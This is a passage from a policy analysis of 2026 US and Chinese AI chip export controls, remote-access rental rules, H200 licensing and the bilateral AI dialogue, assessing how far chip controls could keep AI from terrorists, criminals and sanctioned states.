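Downloading an open-weight model is the easiest way around chip controls. In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. In October it estimated a lag of six to seven months for computer attacks alone. A developer can't recall a model's parameters after releasing them, and copies can run on private machines that nobody monitors.

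Almost anyone can get the smaller models. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year or less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3.5, a family of Chinese models released in February 2026 with official instructions and compressed versions for running them on people's own machines. The paper argues that rules based on computing power work well on the companies that train the biggest models, but offer much less control over small models after their release.

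Actors can also rent chips instead of buying them, as Chinese companies have done in Southeast Asia. BIS now maintains that its rules have forbidden this since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand with the help of distilled American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. If he is right, Moonshot combined two of these substitutes, renting and distillation.

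The new rental rule will do little to stop a small group. Eight H100s are about one per cent of its threshold, and it applies to customers based on where they or their parent companies are headquartered. A terrorist cell renting through a front company in Europe would still have to pass the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, which examine who the customer is and what it wants.

People can also use a closed model with stolen login details or a false identity. They are then using the AI company's chips, and the company may notice and close the account. Puri notes that OpenAI has shut down accounts used for computer attacks, and he expects such closures to make models that run offline more attractive to criminals.

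Finally, someone could steal the weights of a closed model and have its full abilities without any lag. Barnett notes that thieves can copy weights like any other software, and that nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone. Such a theft is probably beyond most terrorist groups, but a state might manage it and would then need chips only to run the model. The best protection is good security at the AI companies.

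### Are chips the right target?

Ball, an American policy researcher, accepts that "there is no frontier AI without frontier compute" and thinks the export controls on China have worked reasonably well. But he notes that even prominent supporters expect the controls to deny a determined adversary the wider benefits of using AI throughout its economy, not to stop it from building a few leading models. If a leading model is effectively a weapon, he argues, export controls are unlikely to keep it from an enemy. He also thinks that each new restriction gives other countries more reason to build their own chip industries, and that the controls will stop working once they do.

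Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND and one of those supporters, agrees about the facts. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, he compares chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many or sell them cheaply. That is a serious handicap for China, but a group planning one attack may need only one product.

Lowering the thresholds far enough to stop small harmful users would stop legitimate work first. Puri measured the computing that ordinary businesses and universities need for tasks such as transcribing customer service calls, predicting protein structures and detecting spam. Every task needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns he had studied. Sastry and colleagues also list dangerous specialised models that need little computing as a limit of their approach.

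The case for controlling chips is much stronger when an actor wants to run AI on a large scale. Recent models "reason" before they answer, generating a lot of intermediate text. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim gives the example of a model that used to answer in one second and now takes ten, during which nobody else can use those chips. An intelligence service that wanted AI agents to search thousands of networks for weaknesses, or to watch a whole population, could do less with every chip it lacked. With eight H100s it could run one copy of a large model, and with 20,000 it could run more than a thousand, each working on many tasks at once.

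Barnett adds a reason to control chips that doesn't depend on what today's models can do. Governments may one day decide they have to restrain AI development, and by then it may be too late to find the chips. He thinks widespread proliferation of AI hardware may be "effectively irreversible", and nobody can say in advance how much proliferation would be too much. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, act against smuggling, and encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres, which are easier to watch.

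The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI shows how strict the later restraint might have to be. It would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At the rate assumed above, 16 H100s would take five years to reach that limit, while 750 would take 39 days.

This is a reasonable argument for keeping records, which cost little compared with the treaty they would make possible. It is a weaker argument that the records would protect anyone from terrorists. The MIRI plan mainly addresses future systems that escape human control, and it relies on preventing dangerous models from being trained. Barnett admits that once such a model exists, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips, which may be prohibitively difficult. He also expects controls on computing power to become infeasible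 if methods improve enough that one consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model.

### For whom the controls matter

Chip controls are unlikely to stop a sanctioned state altogether from training its own models or using AI throughout its armed forces and security services, but they can delay its programme, limit its size and raise its cost. Such a state needs thousands of chips over many years, plus replacements and spare parts, and each purchase gives investigators another chance to detect it. The same applies to a very rich non-state group with similar ambitions, if one exists.

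Chip controls probably do more to limit how many victims a criminal gang can attack at once than to stop it from attacking at all. A gang can rent computing power or use other people's accounts, so customer checks by cloud and AI companies may matter more than export licences.

Chip controls do very little to stop a terrorist cell with a few skilled members and a downloaded model. The cell's capabilities depend mainly on which models developers release, what dangerous knowledge those models contain and how hard it is to get the materials for an attack. An agreement covering only chips would therefore help most against sanctioned states, about which Washington and Beijing often disagree, and least against terrorists, whom both condemn.

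## Where do American and Chinese interests meet, and where do they conflict?

Neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to use AI against its power grid or its people, and neither gains from letting them have chips. But US chip controls mainly target China, which sees them as an attempt to hold back its economy, and the two governments disagree about which states are dangerous.

### The case for a shared interest

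Two American and two Chinese scholars make the case for cooperation in a collection of short essays that grew out of talks on AI and national security. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run these talks since October 2019. Diplomats call this a Track II dialogue, in which participants do not speak for their governments.

In the opening essay, *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan argues that American and Chinese companies develop the vast majority of the best AI models, and that the two countries have the most powerful computing clusters. Both also have banks, utilities and a public to protect. Chan is especially worried about biological weapons, because AI tools could guide a non-expert through obtaining the materials, making the agent and dispersing it. Because the two countries are rivals, there is also a danger that a group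 could attack one and make the attack look as if it came from the other.

Chan proposes common guidelines on what AI models should refuse to do, so that malicious users can't pick whichever country's models are less strict. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, and to set up an emergency line for working out who is behind an attack. The governments have cooperated before on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, though he admits this was limited. None of his proposals concerns chips.

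Michael O'Hanlon supports these ideas but expects AI to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology, because computers and biological laboratories lack large, distinctive sites that inspectors can recognise. This applies more to a single server than to the data centres that train leading models. O'Hanlon thinks such measures will probably work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of using advanced technology against one another. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for living together. He does not link this to chips, but a war over Taiwan would also be fought over the factories that make most advanced chips.

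Zheng Lefeng argues that cooperation between the two rivals in this area depends less on "mutual restraint on national AI development" than on a shared incentive to keep non-state actors away from dangerous capabilities and "enabling inputs". Each country could keep building AI as fast as it liked. If chips are among the enabling inputs, the two governments could restrict non-state actors' access to them without resolving their dispute over China's access.

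Zheng does not say whether chips are included, but does name computing power among the resources that have spread widely through the civilian economy. Zheng also gives reasons to doubt that controlling such resources would work. Nuclear nonproliferation relied on strict control of materials, governments' duty to regulate their own companies and citizens, and general agreement that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng thinks this system can't simply be transferred to AI, which is cheap, commercial and easy to copy, and that the world can't rely on "quantitative limits or material controls" this time. Zheng therefore does not rule out cooperation on chips, but does not recommend it either.

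Qi Haotian, the other Chinese contributor, gives three conditions for cooperation to be feasible:

- It should deal with specific dangerous uses, such as breaking into computer networks or designing pathogens, and leave political values aside.
- It should start with small steps, such as parallel safety practices or technical exchanges, so that the two sides build trust through practice.
- It should be compatible with economic development, especially in poorer countries, and not block legitimate uses of AI.

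Chip controls fit the first condition badly, because the same server can help a hospital or a hacker and an export licence covers the server rather than how it is later used. The second is easier to meet, since the two governments could begin by exchanging the names of a few front companies that work for groups both ban. The third conflicts with current American policy. Qi would rather strengthen institutions and technical safeguards than impose "broad limitations on capability diffusion", but Washington's controls limit the spread of the most capable chips.

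### What Washington sells to China

The United States is willing to let China buy some advanced chips. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has about the same rated computing power as the H100 but more memory, and Nvidia has since released faster chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse licences for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, but it now considers applications case by case.

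US-approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China carry strict conditions, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Sales must not reduce the supply for American customers, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures that include screening its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, so Nvidia has to import them from Asia first and pay a 25 per cent tariff. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) adds that applicants must provide safeguards on remote access.

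Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that only exports from the United States qualify for the new treatment. BIS still presumes it will refuse re-exports from other countries and transfers within China. So a company in Shenzhen that buys H200s under a licence can't lawfully pass them on to one in Shanghai unless BIS makes an exception. Chinese buyers therefore already have to know their customers, control who logs in and keep the chips where they are, which is some of what a joint arrangement against rogue actors would require. But they do this to satisfy an American agency, which can't visit them without MOFCOM's consent.

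The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the scale of the planned trade on 19 November 2026 in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have given China about a third more computing power than all the chips smuggled in by the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's median estimate.

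Far fewer chips arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, for the whole chip generation that includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped these shipments, and the company has not publicly explained why. Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion would buy only about 77,000 chips at the price of about $31,000 that Scher and colleagues give for an H100.

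Some of the approved buyers have alarmed members of Congress. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that BIS had cleared 272,000 chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. All four are now on the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of aiding China's military. Only Tencent was formally on the list when BIS gave its approval, because the Pentagon had added the other three in February but then withdrew that version, and did not list them again until June. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, still called it "astonishing" that such companies received over 30 per cent of the approved chips.

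The House committee also alleges that Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales. A separate investigation by The New York Times found that an approved buyer, New Matrix, had listed an office near Beijing that was empty. The property's managing agency had no record of the company, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, and New Matrix's owners had ties to a private equity firm under American restrictions. Two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front. If they are right, BIS failed to notice this even with a licence application in hand, which is when it has the most control.

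### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to end the overseas rentals that gave Chinese companies access to chips they couldn't buy. Its stated aim is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. It covers companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or any country in group D:5, so it also applies to Russian, Iranian and North Korean companies. But Chinese companies are the main target among those known to rent at this scale.

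The rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will give such companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together, so a Malaysian operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips between two sites that share their workload. The operator also needs a licence if it installs the chips for a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese company, even if it had no part in the original export.

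Data centres already renting to Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case. BIS exempts systems used only to recommend products or posts.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of what BIS calls a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed. For other companies, BIS will consider how good the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026). The Commerce Department also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the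 United Arab Emirates as facing a new licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved entities, but BIS's summary names only the five countries.

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025 and neither administration enforced. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled exports of the parameters of some advanced models. The new rule drops the control on model parameters, although a stolen or leaked model could be more useful to a small group than a shipment of chips.

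The new rule may not survive in its present form. BIS used to advise companies that its export regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it had supported a bill in Congress that would have given it power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether existing law gives BIS that power. The administration also acted in haste. The Commerce Department issued the rule without the usual advance notice and public comment, as Johnson notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

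### Why Beijing objects

Two Chinese ministries condemned the rule on 17 November. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Long-arm jurisdiction is Beijing's usual term for a country's attempts to apply its own law to people and companies abroad. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for talks, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports.

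MOFCOM had made a similar complaint in June, when the Commerce Department moved to close what it called regulatory loopholes, so the anger in November was not just about timing. Chen Hong, a Chinese academic quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, blamed the rule on domestic political pressure and power struggles between American departments. The rule's unusual authorship gives his explanation some support.

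A stronger argument behind these complaints is that any agreement to stop diversion has to settle whose licences count. Most advanced chips are American designs, so under the present rules BIS would decide who may buy them. Chinese customs officers would then enforce its decisions, in many cases against Chinese companies. An agreement made in the name of "nonproliferation" would oblige other countries to uphold American control of the supply, and China would get no vote on the licences.

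The November rule helps explain this fear. An American cloud company can now build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can, which is a commercial advantage whatever the security reasons. BIS had also been willing to let Tencent buy 150,000 chips, about 200 times as many as a foreign data centre may now rent to it without a licence. To a Chinese official, Washington may seem mainly to want to decide how many chips China gets and to collect a tariff on them. Zheng, who warns against "comprehensive technology denial regimes", and Qi, who warns against "technological exclusion", express the same worry more politely.

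The argument doesn't rule out every form of cooperation. Smugglers do move chips through Malaysia and Singapore. An agreement could let each government license its own country's chips without the other's permission, with Beijing deciding who may buy Huawei's Ascend. But as long as most advanced chips are American designs, equal rules would leave Washington making most of the decisions.

### Beijing's own reasons to police chips

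China also stops Nvidia chips at its border. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that customs officers were carrying out strict checks at major ports. They started with the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules and that Beijing had told companies to stop buying. They then extended the checks to more advanced chips smuggled in violation of those rules.

Even chips with an American licence need Beijing's permission to enter China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Beijing allowed the first H200 deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent, granting import licences case by case. Most of the chips each company could buy under its American licence had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese processors and suspects that American ones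 could contain back doors.

Chinese customs can find AI chips when the government tells it to, but its checks cover chips entering China. Keeping chips from North Korea or a foreign criminal gang would require checking those that leave. Beijing's motive is also different, since protecting Huawei's sales gives it no particular reason to care where a smuggled H100 goes after customs turns it away.

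China has also claimed the power to control chips made elsewhere. On 9 October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. The ministry would review applications individually if the materials were for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for developing AI with potential military uses, and would normally refuse them if the end use was terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The rules might have required foreign chipmakers to tell Beijing what their chips were for, although Beijing objects when Washington asks for the same information.

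MOFCOM suspended the measure in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with the United States, before its rules on foreign-made goods took effect. The suspension was originally to last until 10 November 2026. The truce is now due to expire in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, and the measure could return if the truce collapses. The measure weakens China's objection in principle to long-arm jurisdiction and shows that both governments now use similar legal tools, including a ban on supplying terrorists.

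### The American case for distrust

American sceptics can argue that Beijing benefits too much from diversion to help stop it. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power. Beijing has left their sale legal, and its officials could have found some of the purchases in the same government records that C4ADS searched. Under an agreement, Beijing might also learn which smuggling routes American investigators knew about, but act only when doing so would not hurt its own industry.

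The customs campaign is evidence against the view that Beijing will take every Nvidia chip it can get. But if officers could find smuggled chips in late 2025, the government probably could have looked for them earlier and may have chosen not to.

Even if Beijing tolerates the smuggling, no published evidence shows that the central government organises it. The known cases involve private brokers and companies that wanted computing power. Beijing's interest in smuggled chips may also shrink if Chinese processors improve, though there is no guarantee that they will soon. For now, the sceptics have a good argument against relying on Beijing to keep chips from Chinese companies, but a weaker one against asking it to keep them from a terrorist group, because China gains nothing from that trade.

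### Which states are rogue?

North Korea is the easiest case for cooperation. In December 2017 China voted for a United Nations Security Council resolution that bans countries from supplying North Korea with machinery and electrical equipment. Those customs categories include computers and integrated circuits, so the ban already covers both Nvidia servers and Ascend chips. The United States could ask China to enforce it without seeking a new commitment. But China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing ones, while China abstained.

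The United States and China disagree about which United Nations sanctions on Iran are in force. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of earlier sanctions in September 2025, and the United States supported them. China and Russia argued that the three countries had no right to do so. An attempt to draw up a shared list of prohibited buyers would therefore run into this legal dispute before the two governments could discuss chips.

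Russia is the hardest case because China would have to act against one of its closest partners to enforce restrictions it regards as illegitimate. The United States has restricted exports of chips and many other goods to Russia since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia can veto any United Nations sanctions, which leaves only unilateral sanctions, and Beijing rejects those. This disagreement also matters most in practice, because AI chips have reached Russia.

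Washington also could not ask Beijing to keep chips from the countries in group D:5, because China is in that group and would be enforcing an embargo against itself. The two governments would need a separate list, and North Korea may be the only one of the three countries that both would put on it.

### Would a deal limited to non-state groups avoid the conflict?

Limiting an agreement to terrorists and criminals would avoid the dispute over Russia and Iran. It would also follow Zheng's reasoning closely, since neither government would have to accept limits on its own AI programme or approve of the other's export controls. Washington would not have to relax the November rule.

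The two governments would still have to agree on which groups to keep chips from. Washington treats Hamas and Hezbollah as terrorist organisations, and Beijing does not. Beijing regards the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, as a serious terrorist threat, but the State Department removed it from one of its terrorist lists in 2020, saying there had been no credible evidence for over a decade that it still existed. American officials would also worry that China might use the terrorist label against peaceful Uyghur activists abroad. The UN Security Council's list of people and groups linked to al-Qaida and Islamic State would be a safer starting point. Governments must already prevent anyone from making funds or economic resources available to those on the list, and economic resources would seem to include servers.

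A bigger problem is that investigators can't tell who a front company is buying for until they follow the chips. A front company in Malaysia looks much the same whether it is buying for a criminal gang, a Russian weapons maker or a Chinese university. Qi makes the general point that state and non-state networks overlap, often with private companies and cloud providers in between. If American officials asked their Chinese counterparts to trace a suspicious shipment, the trail might well lead to a Chinese company that the American rules were meant to stop. Each request could also expose an intelligence source or a company's customer, so officials on both sides would have a reason to withhold the most useful information.

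The narrower deal would avoid the dispute over which states may have chips, but some of it would return whenever investigators didn't yet know who the buyer was. The two countries could most easily share cases in which investigators started with a known terrorist or criminal and traced the chips back to the supplier. There may be very few such cases, since no publicly documented diversion of AI chips has ended with a terrorist group.

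## What have the two governments agreed so far?

Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI, to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of their announced AI commitments mentions chips or diversion. The nearest thing is a remark by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, in May 2026 about a "protocol" to keep powerful AI models from non-state actors.

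### Geneva, Lima and Busan

The first official talks devoted to AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. American officials said beforehand that Washington's technology policies were not up for negotiation. Afterwards the two delegations published separate summaries instead of a joint statement. Both described an exchange of views on the risks of AI. The Americans also said they had raised concerns about misuse of the technology, including by China. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry, which include export controls.

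Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when, according to both governments, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest commitment in the record because the two governments' accounts of it agree. It is also narrow, and neither government offered a way to check it.

President Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mainly to settle a trade truce. The Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among the promising areas for cooperation, along with combating telecom fraud and money laundering. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips, but he was referring to what Nvidia might sell to China.

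Under the truce, Beijing suspended its new rare-earth rules, and Washington suspended for a year a BIS rule that extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. That rule would have covered many subsidiaries that BIS had never named. Both governments treated export controls as concessions to exchange, and the American concession made diversion a little easier.

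### Beijing and the "protocol"

Accounts differ slightly on what Trump and Xi decided about AI in Beijing in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that they agreed to launch talks between their governments. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the idea of an official dialogue came up but the two sides did not formalise it at the time.

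Bessent's "protocol" also dates from this visit. It is the only item in the diplomatic record aimed directly at non-state actors, and it covers models rather than chips. That may be the right priority for dealing with a terrorist cell. But such a protocol would have to address open-weight models, and Chinese companies release many of the best ones. Bessent seems to have had this in mind in September, when he told Axios that the dialogue should "cover both open and closed weight models", according to Daily Sabah's *US ready to raise AI concerns in China talks*.

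The protocol has not become a published commitment, and it does not appear in the AI passages of either government's account of the September summit. Bessent may have been describing what the United States hoped for, or the two sides may have made the idea part of the wider dialogue.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The talks lasted about nine hours, according to 余's *中美人工智能對話啟動 美方倡設通報機制*, a report for a Hong Kong news agency. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. In its statement that day, China said only that the two sides had held a dialogue on AI-related questions.

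Greer made the most direct official statement about chips. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports him saying that American export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. They could still have discussed chips in another part of the nine hours, but his statement shows that American officials meant to keep export controls separate from AI.

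Trump then hosted Xi in Washington on 24 September. According to the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a channel for incidents. The next session was to take place by November.

The Chinese account agrees on all of this. A statement from China's Ministry of Commerce on 28 September, *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, covers the results of the trade talks under ten headings, including tariffs, coal, farm goods, banking, flights and, seventh, AI. The statement adds that He and Bessent lead the dialogue and that it is part of the existing mechanism for economic and trade talks.

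None of the ten headings mentions chips or export controls. But the eighth extends the 2025 truce to 10 January 2027, including each side's suspension of certain "non-tariff measures", a category that included export controls in the original truce. So the only export controls covered in the September talks were ones the two governments had already agreed to suspend, and they were in a different part of the agenda from AI.

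The most visible disagreement was over what to call the technology. The White House reported that both countries would use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry did not adopt the term but replied that it respected the American wording.

Trump also limited how far the dialogue could go. He told reporters that the United States was ahead, so he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His remark is a bad sign for proposals such as a shared record of where the most capable chips are, which would require some opening up.

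### What is the incident channel for?

Both governments say they have agreed to create the channel, but they have not published its rules. After the Washington summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Bessent spoke about the channel again on 10 November but did not say whether it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* noted that the channel's scope and operation were still unclear at the time of the Shenzhen meeting.

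Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that for such a channel to work, each government must name the officials who will answer, and the two must agree on how to classify incidents and what to do in an emergency. Sun thinks they can do this without trusting each other, since they only have to accept that both are vulnerable. Experience with earlier hotlines is less encouraging. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Washington called an accident, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

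Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, points out that the plan leaves out private companies. This is a serious gap because the companies that develop AI or run data centres will often be the first to notice an attack, and governments can't pass on a warning until those companies alert them.

Once an attack had begun, the channel could work much like the emergency line that Kyle Chan proposed for working out who was responsible. But if fifty servers went missing from a warehouse in Malaysia, the diversion would probably not qualify as a national security incident, and by the time someone used them for an attack, it would be too late to intercept them.

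### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. Bessent had said in a speech on 10 November the meeting would advance the AI dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

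*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026) is the official Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump, published by the state news agency Xinhua. Only one sentence of Xi's remarks in the account concerns AI. He says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump names "super intelligence" as an area for closer cooperation, along with farm goods and energy. The account mentions neither chips nor the incident channel. Xi also praises joint work against drugs and telecom fraud, which largely targets non-state criminals, but he does not connect it to AI.

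Washington had not published its own account of the meeting when Bloomberg reported on it in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, so the American version comes mostly from interviews. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. If so, they extended the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to all major military operations. In the Chinese account, human control appears only in general terms. Neither government has explained how such an agreement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

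Trump announced on the same day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would cover or when officials would negotiate them. He had already told NBC that both leaders favoured at least some minimal limits. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting. He may see no contradiction, since a deal between two governments need not involve anyone else.

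Trump talked about chips at his press briefing, but again as exports to China. He said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though China would then make its own.

The dialogue's second session was due by the end of November. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from UDN, gave the date as November 27 and said preparations were under way within the trade talks. It cited no official document for the date, so it is weak evidence that the session took place then.

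Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The reported agenda is tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the future of the truce after 10 January. In Shenzhen, they agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The plan could cover chip diversion, but neither government has publicly proposed this.

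### Who takes part

Two economic officials, Bessent and He, lead the dialogue. On the American side, published accounts of the New York talks name Bessent and Greer but nobody from BIS. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees BIS, attended the Shenzhen summit, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. The summit lasted about an hour and was poorly suited to technical discussions of end users.

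China's export control authority, MOFCOM, is closer to the talks, at least formally, because it also conducts much of the country's trade diplomacy. Its negotiator Li Chenggang took part in New York, but no published account shows that the ministry's licensing officials attended. UDN's list of Xi's delegation in Shenzhen includes the finance and foreign ministers but not the commerce minister.

The people who run the AI dialogue are nevertheless well informed about chips. Bessent's department helped draft the November chip rule. He could raise diversion with He Lifeng at any session, so its absence from the agenda looks deliberate. In 2023, the two commerce ministries also set up an information exchange on export controls, which would be a more natural place for a tip about a missing shipment.

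### Why keep chips out of the AI talks?

American officials have good reason to fear that if they asked China to help stop chip diversion, Chinese officials would ask them to relax export controls on China in return. In the Busan truce, the United States had already agreed to suspend an export control rule in return for concessions. Keeping chips out of the AI dialogue lets Bessent discuss shared dangers without negotiating over the controls.

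American politics also make cooperation harder. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats have signalled they will press the administration for stricter chip controls when the new Congress takes office in January. After the scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive, even a modest arrangement with China on chips could look like a concession.

Beijing has a different reason to avoid the subject, since it does not want to help enforce American licences. Chinese officials also have more leverage in trade talks, where they can threaten to restrict rare earths and other minerals. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team before Miami. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was not surprised that the Chinese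 account of Shenzhen left out chips, because he thought Beijing wanted to emphasise the overall direction of relations.

Keeping chip controls out of the dialogue has had some success. Two days after his government condemned the chip rule, Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety. He might have found that harder if the dialogue had included chip controls.

But the separation also means that nobody in the AI dialogue is responsible for stopping diversion, and that in the trade talks a request to trace a shipment competes with tariffs, soybeans and rare earths. The officials who discuss dangerous models may also overlook who has enough chips to run those models on a large scale, which is a basic part of the threat.

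The separation does not fully protect the AI talks either. They are part of the same trade process as the truce and have the same two leaders, so if the truce collapses in January, the AI talks could end too.

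## How did rivals keep nuclear material from third parties?

The United States and China have kept chips out of their AI talks, but both have worked with a rival before to keep nuclear material from others. In the 1960s and 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for nuclear exports while each had thousands of warheads ready to use against the other. China stayed outside those rules for more than twenty years and then adopted them one at a time. In 2017 and 2018, it worked with the United States to remove weapons-grade uranium from research reactors in Ghana and Nigeria.

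### The treaty and the gap in it

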